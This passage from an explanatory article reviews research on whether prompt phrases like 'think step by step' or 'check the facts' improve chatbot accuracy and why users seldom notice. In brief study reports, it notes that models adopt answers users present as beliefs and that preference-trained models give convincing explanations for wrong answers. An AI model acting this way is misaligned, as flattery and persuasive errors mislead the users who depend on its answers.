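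Zhang's larger test, on 29 open models, is less encouraging. Asking for a revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 models on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on a test of causal inference. Zhang also compared five wordings of the request on BoolQ, using 11 models. All five lowered average accuracy. The neutral wording lowered it least, and wordings that pushed the model to change its answer lowered it more.

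The largest gain on GSM8K in that study was Llama 3.1 8B's, from 17.4% to 43.0% after revision. Wu and Yao (2025), in *Asking LLMs to Verify First is Almost Free Lunch*, measured 84.2% for the same model on the same benchmark when they just asked it to think step by step. The model's first answers in Zhang's run probably contained little reasoning. If so, the revision recovered only part of the accuracy that a step-by-step phrase would have given.

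### Chain-of-Verification

A model that can see its draft while checking it may repeat the draft's mistakes. *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) describes a four-step method intended to avoid this.

1. The model writes a draft: Erwin Schrödinger, Lise Meitner and Ernst Mach.
2. It lists questions that would test the draft, such as "Where was Ernst Mach born?"
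3. It answers each question. In the strictest version it does so in a separate prompt, without seeing the draft, and replies that Mach was born in Moravia.
4. It compares the replies with the draft and rewrites the list without Mach.

The method depends on the model correctly answering a direct question about a fact it got wrong in a list. In *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025) tested this and other correction methods on about 100 questions from each of seven benchmarks. The table shows averages over several models. AQUA is a set of multiple-choice questions, and HumanEval tests programming.

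| Benchmark | Plain prompt | Step-by-step prompt | Chain-of-Verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 80.8% | 83.3% | 83.0% |
| CommonsenseQA | 80.0% | 78.0% | 78.5% |
| GPQA | 18.6% | 16.5% | 37.4% |
| GSM8K | 86.5% | 92.0% | 92.2% |
| AQUA | 61.2% | 60.2% | 71.1% |
| MATH | 75.1% | 72.6% | 79.3% |
| HumanEval | 72.7% | 60.1% | 77.0% |

Chain-of-Verification improved on the plain prompt in six of the seven tests, but a step-by-step prompt did just as well on GSM8K and HotpotQA. The huge gain on GPQA is hard to believe because the plain prompt scored below 25%, the score expected from guessing among the four options. This suggests either that the models didn't see the options or that the scoring missed many answers. On a sample of MATH problems, Chain-of-Verification used 2,019 tokens per problem, compared with 791 for the plain prompt.

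That test also used a single call to the model for each problem, so the draft was probably still in the model's context when it answered its checking questions. If so, the test left out the method's most important feature, which is answering those questions without the draft.

Tie and colleagues tested Chain-of-Verification with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on three of the hardest question sets. The method corrected 40.8% of the wrong answers and changed 7.5% of the right answers to wrong ones. By the formula above, those rates raise accuracy only for a model that starts below about 84%. They would lower the accuracy of a model that starts at 95% by about 5 points, although a model may well spoil fewer right answers on easy questions.

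### Verifying a supplied answer first

Wu and Yao reversed the usual order by giving the model a candidate answer to check before asking it to solve the problem step by step. The candidate can be arbitrary. They used "1" for every mathematics problem and a random option for GPQA, and told the model that the candidate might be wrong.

Their example is a well-known puzzle. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and the tempting but wrong answer is that the ball costs 10 cents. If the model first checks whether the ball could cost $1, it has to write that the bat would cost $2 and the total would be $3. Both conditions, the price difference and the total, are now in the text, and the model is more likely to use them to reach the correct answer of 5 cents.

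Wu and Yao compared this with an ordinary step-by-step prompt, so the gains below come on top of those from reasoning in writing.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 79.0% → 87.2% | 59.8% → 65.6% | 30.8% → 32.3% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 90.9% → 95.8% | 75.6% → 78.8% | 42.4% → 44.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 74.1% → 80.2% | 42.2% → 48.6% | 31.4% → 32.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.2% → 88.6% | 45.6% → 52.6% | 27.1% → 30.3% |

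The gains in mathematics are consistent across models and required 37% to 46% more tokens. The gains on GPQA Diamond are too small to separate from chance with 198 questions. These include the paper's most striking claim, that the method cut Gemini 3 Pro's errors on that benchmark by about 30%, to reach 94.9%. That is a drop from about 14 wrong answers to about 10.

In the mathematics prompts, Wu and Yao also wrote the first words of the model's answer ("If the answer 1 is correct,"), which someone typing into a chatbot usually can't do. The method sometimes led models into errors. One rejected the supplied answer to a problem about a house whose value rose by 150%, then took this to mean that the house was worth 150% of its old price.

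For tasks such as programming, where giving the model an arbitrary answer to check is useless, Wu and Yao had it write a solution first. They then gave it that solution without the reasoning, in a fresh prompt, and asked it to verify the solution and solve the problem again. Llama 3.1 8B passed 90.2% of HumanEval problems this way, compared with 81.1% on its first attempt and 85.9% when it revised its solution with its earlier reasoning in view.

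Gupta and colleagues found that models often adopt an answer that the user presents as a belief, a risk that the benchmark results do not show. An obviously arbitrary guess, labelled as possibly wrong, is safer to supply than a plausible one that the user seems to believe.

### Why models miss their own mistakes

A model that learned the wrong date for an event will probably give the same date when it checks, because it draws on the same knowledge. A slip in arithmetic is different, since the model can redo the sum and get it right. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, examined this with 37 models on nine benchmarks. One model wrote solutions and another, or the same one, judged whether each was right. They measured the benefit of judging as

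verifier gain = share of accepted answers that are right − accuracy of all answers

Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 answers right, and the checker accepts 54 of those and 20 of the 40 wrong ones. Then 54 of the 74 accepted answers are right, or 73%, a gain of 13 points. If the checker instead accepts 36 of the wrong answers, 54 of the 90 accepted answers are right, or 60%, the same as without checking.

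Models gained least from judging their own solutions and most from judging solutions by a different developer's models. They accepted each other's mistakes more often when their solutions were more similar. Training models to reason made them better at solving problems but also more likely to accept their own wrong answers. A different company's chatbot is therefore a better choice for checking an answer than the one that wrote it.

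Checking also helped more on Sudoku, logic puzzles and mathematics than on questions that test knowledge. To check a Sudoku, a model only has to look for repeated digits, but judging a claim about chemistry takes almost the same knowledge as making it.

Convincing written reasoning can also make a model less likely to correct a mistake. Huang and Zhang replaced Claude Sonnet 4.6's earlier answer with a mechanically written one that showed full working and contained an error at one step. When a user then disputed the answer, the model was 29 to 41 percentage points less likely to drop it than when the conversation contained only the wrong result. This is a reason to ask for a check in a new chat, without the original reasoning.

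### Checking with web search

A model that checks its own answer relies on the same knowledge that produced it, and outside sources address this problem. Tie and colleagues compared Chain-of-Verification with RARR, a method that looks up evidence and revises the answer to fit it. RARR corrected 47.1% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's wrong answers and made 4.5% of its right answers wrong, both better results than Chain-of-Verification's.

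Web search can introduce new errors. *Look It Up* (2025) compared answers from four GPT and Claude models with and without their built-in web search. When the models searched, they gave wrong answers to roughly 9% to 14% of the questions they had answered correctly from memory. Many answers that were wrong without search were still wrong with it.

There is little direct evidence on whether typing "check the facts" makes a chatbot search the web. A chatbot with a search tool usually has hidden instructions about when to use it. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) extracted these instructions from the system prompts of three OpenAI models and swapped them between models to separate their effect from the model's. A user's phrase adds to these instructions. A user who types "Search the web and link the source for each claim" at least asks for a specific action, and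 can see whether the chatbot did it.

A fair test would also have to catch models that agree with any claim they are given. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) has a suitable design. It tests models with search on pairs of claims, one with a current value and one with an outdated value, so a model that confirms everything gets half of them wrong.

Once a model has searched, making it search more adds little. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026), a single round of retrieval found the complete evidence for all but two claims. An agent that could keep searching made 8 to 11 model calls per claim and passed less of that evidence to the final judgement. A controller that decided when to check further corrected seven verdicts and made one worse. It gained 1 to 4 points but more than doubled the number of calls. In *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate model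 in the search test and searched less often than other top models.

### Models that check without being asked

Reasoning models often check their work while they reason. Lu and colleagues found phrases such as "let me check" and "wait" in 96% of solutions from Qwen3 and 73% of those from DeepSeek's reasoning models, but in only 1% to 2% of those from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. This may be why the newer models gained almost nothing from a separate check of their own answers.

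Much of this checking is wasted. In *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026), Long, Jiang and colleagues split the reasoning of four open models on competition mathematics into steps and had GPT-5 label them. In about a third of the steps, the models commented on or reconsidered their own reasoning. For Qwen3-8B, 40% to 58% of those steps rechecked an earlier result, and 85% to 95% of the rechecks only confirmed it. The models reconsidered most often on MATH-500, the easiest of the four benchmarks.

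Although few rechecks are useful, interrupting all of them lowers accuracy. When Long and colleagues did this with a sentence such as "This result does not require further checking", reasoning became 11% to 13% shorter, but average accuracy fell by 1.4 to 2.5 points. Interrupting only the kinds of recheck that had rarely found errors shortened reasoning by 8% to 9% and kept average accuracy within a point of the original. After a weaker interruption, "No need to check", the model often started checking again a few words later.

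Developers can also train a model to check itself. Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026), in *Do I Really Know?*, trained models on examples in which the model answers a factual question, asks itself a related question, answers both again and compares the results. The model replies if the answers agree and abstains if they don't. The researchers skipped the passages with false answers during training so that the model would learn the procedure but not the errors.

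On trivia questions, this training cut Gemma 2 9B's wrong answers from 22.0% to about 10%, while its right answers fell from 77.0% to about 74.5%. A simpler training method, which taught the model to abstain on questions it had got wrong, reduced wrong answers to 6.9% but also reduced right answers to 64.3%. The training taught the model to recognise many of its doubtful answers, but not to replace them with correct ones.

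## Why users notice little improvement

Researchers have asked users how they write prompts, how confident they feel and how much they trust a chatbot, but have seldom asked whether adding "think step by step" or "check the facts" made the answers more accurate. The claim that users notice little improvement therefore rests mostly on anecdote, although several findings would explain it if true.

### What users report

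Most people don't use the phrases. Xue, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Users' Prompting Strategies and ChatGPT's Contextual Adaptation Shape Conversational Information-Seeking Experiences*, had 937 US adults talk to ChatGPT about subjects such as vaccines, immigration and highway repairs, and could analyse 747 of the conversations. In 179 of them, the user tried at least one of eight prompting techniques, such as asking for sources or giving the model a role. Only nine people asked for step-by-step reasoning. Even that number may be too high, because the paper's example, a request to break down "the steps we should take" to reverse global warming, asks for a plan of action.

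Enthusiasts report much heavier use. *Prompt Engineering and the Effectiveness of Large Language Models* (Anam, 2025) surveyed 243 people, partly through AI groups on Telegram and Discord. Of these, 97 said they used chain-of-thought prompting, and 84% agreed that clearer and more specific prompts gave better results. This is weak evidence because another table in the same paper adds up to only 47 users of chain-of-thought prompting, and people who believe clear prompts help may not believe that any particular phrase does.

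People also tend to think they prompt well. In *Generative artificial intelligence prompting strategies among Chinese university students across academic tasks* (2026), 70.5% of the students were confident they could change a prompt to correct factual errors or bias, but the survey did not test whether they could.

Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, watched 20 people use Microsoft's Copilot and interviewed them. Almost everyone had a method for writing prompts, but the methods conflicted. Some participants wrote as much detail as possible, while others kept prompts short because they thought the model missed things in long ones. They learned these habits mainly by trial and error, and some from friends and social media. When Copilot gave a poor answer, they often blamed their own wording. Users who blame their wording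 will look for a better phrase after a failure and may never conclude that phrases make little difference.

Published advice is also often based on personal experience. TechRadar's *Ask ChatGPT 'What are you unsure about?'*, from September 2026, recommends that question as a follow-up because ChatGPT often responded by pointing out an assumption it had made, which the writer could then correct. The question may well be useful, since it prompts the user to supply missing information, but the writer did not compare it with any other follow-up.

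The closest thing to a direct test is a small study in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025). Sixteen people used ChatGPT to answer three questions each, then revisited them with follow-up prompts. The researchers suggested asking for a step-by-step explanation, asking why the answer might be wrong, or telling ChatGPT that it was mistaken. In 44 of 47 cases, the participant's final answer stayed the same. In the other three, a wrong answer became right. Participants' confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8.

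These participants perceived more improvement than there was. However, the study had no comparison group that simply asked again, and some participants said they became more confident because ChatGPT repeated its answer.

### A small gain is hard to see

Suppose a phrase raises a model's accuracy from 80% to 84%. Someone asks 20 questions with the phrase and 20 different questions without it, and counts the right answers. The table shows how often each result would occur, with two other cases for comparison.

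| Real effect of the phrase | Questions asked each way | Phrase looks better | Phrase looks worse | Same score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% to 84% | 20 | 55% | 29% | 16% |
| None | 20 | 42% | 42% | 16% |
| 80% to 84% | 100 | 74% | 20% | 6% |

If a user asks 20 questions with a phrase and 20 without it, a phrase that works will look useless or harmful almost half the time, and one that does nothing will look helpful 42% of the time. Even with 100 questions each way, a phrase that works will look useless or harmful about a quarter of the time. Few users keep count over that many questions, and reliably detecting a gain this small takes hundreds, even when the same questions are asked both ways.

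A gain of 4 points means one more right answer in every 25. For many everyday requests the gain is probably smaller. In the survey by Sprague and colleagues, written reasoning added an average of 0.7 points outside mathematics, logic and symbolic tasks, or about one more right answer in every 140. The most common uses in Anam's survey were writing and summarising, which often have no single right answer.

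This explanation needs no assumptions about psychology, and it would be enough by itself to explain why users miss gains of a few points. It can't explain why they would miss a gain like the 30 points that Kojima and colleagues measured on GSM8K in 2022. If a user tried 20 questions with the phrase and 20 without, a jump from 10% to 40% would be obvious as long as they could check the answers.

### Replies that already include an explanation

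Current models often reason without being asked, which makes the real gain smaller. It also makes replies with and without the phrase look alike.

Kim and colleagues found that ChatGPT rarely gave only an answer, even to a yes-or-no question. Its replies to their 12 factual questions ran from 48 to 213 words and generally gave the answer first, followed by supporting details. An explanation that follows the answer can't help the model find it. But a user who sees a paragraph of reasons in both replies can't easily tell that the model worked through the problem in one and justified a guess in the other.

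In mathematics, models usually do the working before they answer, so adding "think step by step" may bring no noticeable improvement. On factual questions, the phrase could lead a model to put its reasoning before its answer, but reasoning usually helps little on such questions.

### Mistakes that users do not see

People mostly ask a chatbot things they don't know, so they often can't tell when an answer has improved. In the first round of Kim and colleagues' study, ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 cases, and participants accepted it in 9 of them. Their average confidence in those 9 wrong answers was 6.15 on a scale of 1 to 7, slightly higher than the 5.97 for the right answers they accepted.

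In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers and colleagues measured how well people could judge a model's answers from its explanations. Participants estimated the probability that each answer was right. The researchers then calculated how often participants gave a randomly chosen right answer a higher probability than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 50%. Participants scored 59% to 60%, while the models' internal probabilities scored about 75% or more.

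On multiple-choice questions, the participants could also replace the model's answer with their own. They kept it 82% of the time. When they changed it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions.

Small errors are especially hard to notice. Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Fakes of Varying Shades*, showed 419 people true answers and two kinds of false ones. For example, when the question was what colour the sun is when seen from space, the true answer was white, the subtly false one pale violet and the blatantly false one neon green. On a scale of 1 to 5, participants rated the accuracy of true answers 3.98 on average, subtly false ones 3.29 and blatantly false ones 2.56. They could tell the groups apart, but rated the subtle falsehoods closer to accurate than inaccurate. A warning that the replies might contain errors lowered the ratings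 to 3.13 for subtly false answers and 2.30 for blatantly false ones, and barely changed those for true answers.

A model that is 80% accurate gives 20 wrong answers per 100 questions, and one that is 84% accurate gives 16. A user who notices one wrong answer in five would see about 3 mistakes instead of 4. A user who cannot check the answers would not notice even a much larger gain.

### Longer answers and misplaced confidence

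A step-by-step phrase usually makes a reply longer, and longer replies seem more trustworthy. This suggests that users would think they see an improvement even when there is none.

Kim and colleagues tested this with 308 people, who answered yes-or-no questions with the help of a fictional AI system called Theta. The researchers had prepared all its replies so that they could control whether each was right, whether it included an explanation and whether it linked to sources. They chose questions that fewer than half of a pilot group had answered correctly, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Each participant saw eight replies, four of them wrong, and was not told which.

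| Theta's reply | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Confidence after right answers (1 to 7) | Confidence after wrong answers (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 4.55 | 4.92 |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 5.26 | 5.47 |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.50 | 5.43 |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 5.83 | 5.61 |

Explanations made people more confident and more likely to agree with Theta, whether it was right or wrong. They also reduced the share of participants who wanted to ask a follow-up question after a right answer, from 71% to 28%. Agreement with wrong answers was high partly because the questions were chosen to have plausible wrong answers, so these figures won't apply to ordinary questions.

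The explanations sometimes contradicted themselves. The wrong reply about Brazil, for example, answered "yes" but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which puts about half of the continent's people in Brazil. Participants agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself in this way and 83.3% of the time when it did not.

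Sources worked better because they made people less likely to accept wrong answers, but 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. Seymour and colleagues also found that people were reassured by Copilot's links without clicking on them. One participant asked about the drawbacks of cooking with thyme. When the interviewer had them look at a cited page, they found that it was about talking to people in distress, the subject of a training course with "Thyme" in its name.

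Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answer but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They had models explain the same answers at three lengths, with medians of 64 to 115 words for the long version, 24 to 34 for the short one and 9 for a bare statement such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]." People scored 54% at telling right answers from wrong ones with the long explanations and 57% with the bare statement.

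In the same experiment, participants trusted an answer less if it began "I am not sure" than if it began "I am sure". They were better at judging the answers when the researchers kept only the replies whose wording matched the model's internal probability. An accuracy request that makes a model sound cautious can therefore help the user, provided the model hedges the answers to which it gives a lower probability. If it hedges everything, the user loses confidence in right and wrong answers alike.

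These experiments used questions that most participants couldn't check. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, tested whether written reasoning helps people who can check the answers. They showed 19 undergraduates, who had passed a test of mathematics and English, answers to competition problems from MATH-500, with or without the model's reasoning. The students judged 83.6% of the answers correctly without the reasoning and 80.9% with it. That is a difference of only four judgements out of 152 in each condition, which may well be chance. Still, the reasoning didn't visibly help, even in a subject where a reader can check every step.

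Zhu and colleagues then used other language models as judges to test more widely. More accurate models tended to make mistakes that were harder to spot from their explanations. The stage of training that teaches a model to write replies people prefer seemed to make this worse. The judges missed some of the small model Tulu 3.1's wrong answers to GSM8K problems when they saw only the answer. Reading the explanation let them catch 71.7% of these before that stage of training and 60.2% after it. Rewriting explanations in a clearer style did not reliably help. For factual questions, it helped to have a stronger model check each claim and mark the doubtful ones.

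Longer replies don't always please people, however. Xue and colleagues found that ChatGPT's replies tended to use more complex language when users made requests about content, such as for sources or steps, and that users rated complex replies lower for quality and intelligence. The conversations were about public issues, not questions with one right answer, and the researchers did not test whether the requests themselves lowered the ratings. Still, a user may find a reasoned reply more convincing but less pleasant to read.

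This weakens the idea that users notice little improvement because of misplaced confidence. Misplaced confidence would instead lead them to see improvements that are not there. It may hide a real gain only because the usual reply is already long and convincing, so a slightly better one doesn't stand out.

### How single trials create firm beliefs

Some people believe strongly in these phrases and others are sceptical, and a single trial can lead someone to either view. The best evidence is the first Prompting Science Report, from March 2025, in which Meincke and colleagues compared "Please" with "I order you" by asking GPT-4o every question 100 times with each phrase.

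On the question where "Please" helped most, the published statistics imply that it succeeded either 73 times out of 100 against 12 for the order, or 88 times against 27. In both cases, a user who tried each opening once would see only "Please" succeed 64% of the time and only the order succeed 3% of the time, and so would have good reason to believe that politeness works. But a user who happened to start with a question that favoured the order would reach the opposite conclusion.

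The ten questions that most favoured "Please" did so by 22 to 61 points, and the ten that most favoured the order did so by 28 to 63. These effects almost cancelled out, amounting to 0.4 points in favour of the order when averaged over all 198 questions. Over the whole set, Meincke and colleagues found a significant difference in only one of six comparisons between the two openings. In that comparison, the smaller model GPT-4o mini did about 6 points better with "Please" when a question counted as correct if most of its 100 answers were right.

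Nobody knows in advance which questions a phrase will help, so a success on one question is a poor guide to the next. Other additions to a prompt are similarly unpredictable. *Empirical Prompt Engineering for Construct Identification with Large Language Models* (2025) tested prompts for recognising psychological themes such as gratitude and found that chain-of-thought prompting made almost no difference on average. For one theme and one model, however, it raised the score from 0.51 to 0.60, on a scale where 1 is perfect. A researcher who had tested only that combination would have concluded that the technique helps.

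Users can misjudge a phrase because they tend to add it after a bad answer, when the next answer is likely to be better anyway. Suppose a model gets a question right on 40% of attempts. A user gets a wrong answer, opens a new chat and asks again with "check the facts" added. If the phrase does nothing, it will still seem to work for four in ten such users. Users who are satisfied with the first answer have no reason to try the phrase, so they don't notice when it would have made a right answer wrong.

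GPT-4o's answers varied over 100 identical requests even though Meincke and colleagues had set the temperature to 0. But many of the people Seymour and colleagues interviewed mistakenly believed that asking Copilot the same question later would give the same answer as long as its sources had not changed. Anyone who believes this will credit an added phrase such as "check the facts" with any difference between two replies.

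### How to test a phrase fairly

A user can avoid most of these errors with a list of questions, a spreadsheet and an afternoon.

1. Collect about 50 questions of the kind you really ask, and write down the correct answers from a reliable source before you see any replies. Leave out questions the chatbot always gets right, since no phrase can improve them.
2. Fix the exact wording of the phrase and use the same model, effort setting and search setting throughout. Turn off the chatbot's memory.
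3. Ask every question three times, each in a new chat: once with the phrase and twice without it. Mix the order, and finish within a few days in case the company updates the model.
4. Copy only the final answers into the spreadsheet, shuffle them and mark them without knowing which prompt each came from. This keeps a long explanation from influencing the marking.
5. Record answers as right, wrong or missing. A phrase such as "say if you don't know" may reduce wrong answers without adding right ones.

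Running the prompt a second time without the phrase shows how often answers change by themselves. If 6 of the 50 answers switch between right and wrong when the prompt stays the same, then 6 switches after adding the phrase are no evidence that it had an effect.

The useful questions for comparing the phrase with the first plain attempt are those that only one of them got right. With ten such questions, the phrase might do better on seven and worse on three. A useless phrase would produce a split at least that wide about 34% of the time, because each question would be like a coin toss. A split of 9 to 1 or wider would happen only about 2% of the time, so that result would be worth taking seriously.

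Fifty questions are enough to detect a large effect. A phrase that raises accuracy by 20 points might correct 12 answers and spoil 2, a split that chance would rarely produce. A gain of 4 points would correct only 2 more answers than it spoiled, and the test would almost certainly miss it. A user who sees an even split can conclude only that the phrase has no large effect on these questions.

Asking each question five times per prompt makes the result for that question more reliable and shows whether the phrase makes answers less consistent, but it doesn't replace testing a wider range of questions. Anyone who tries several phrases should retest the best one on new questions, because the best of several useless phrases will usually seem to help on the questions used to choose it.
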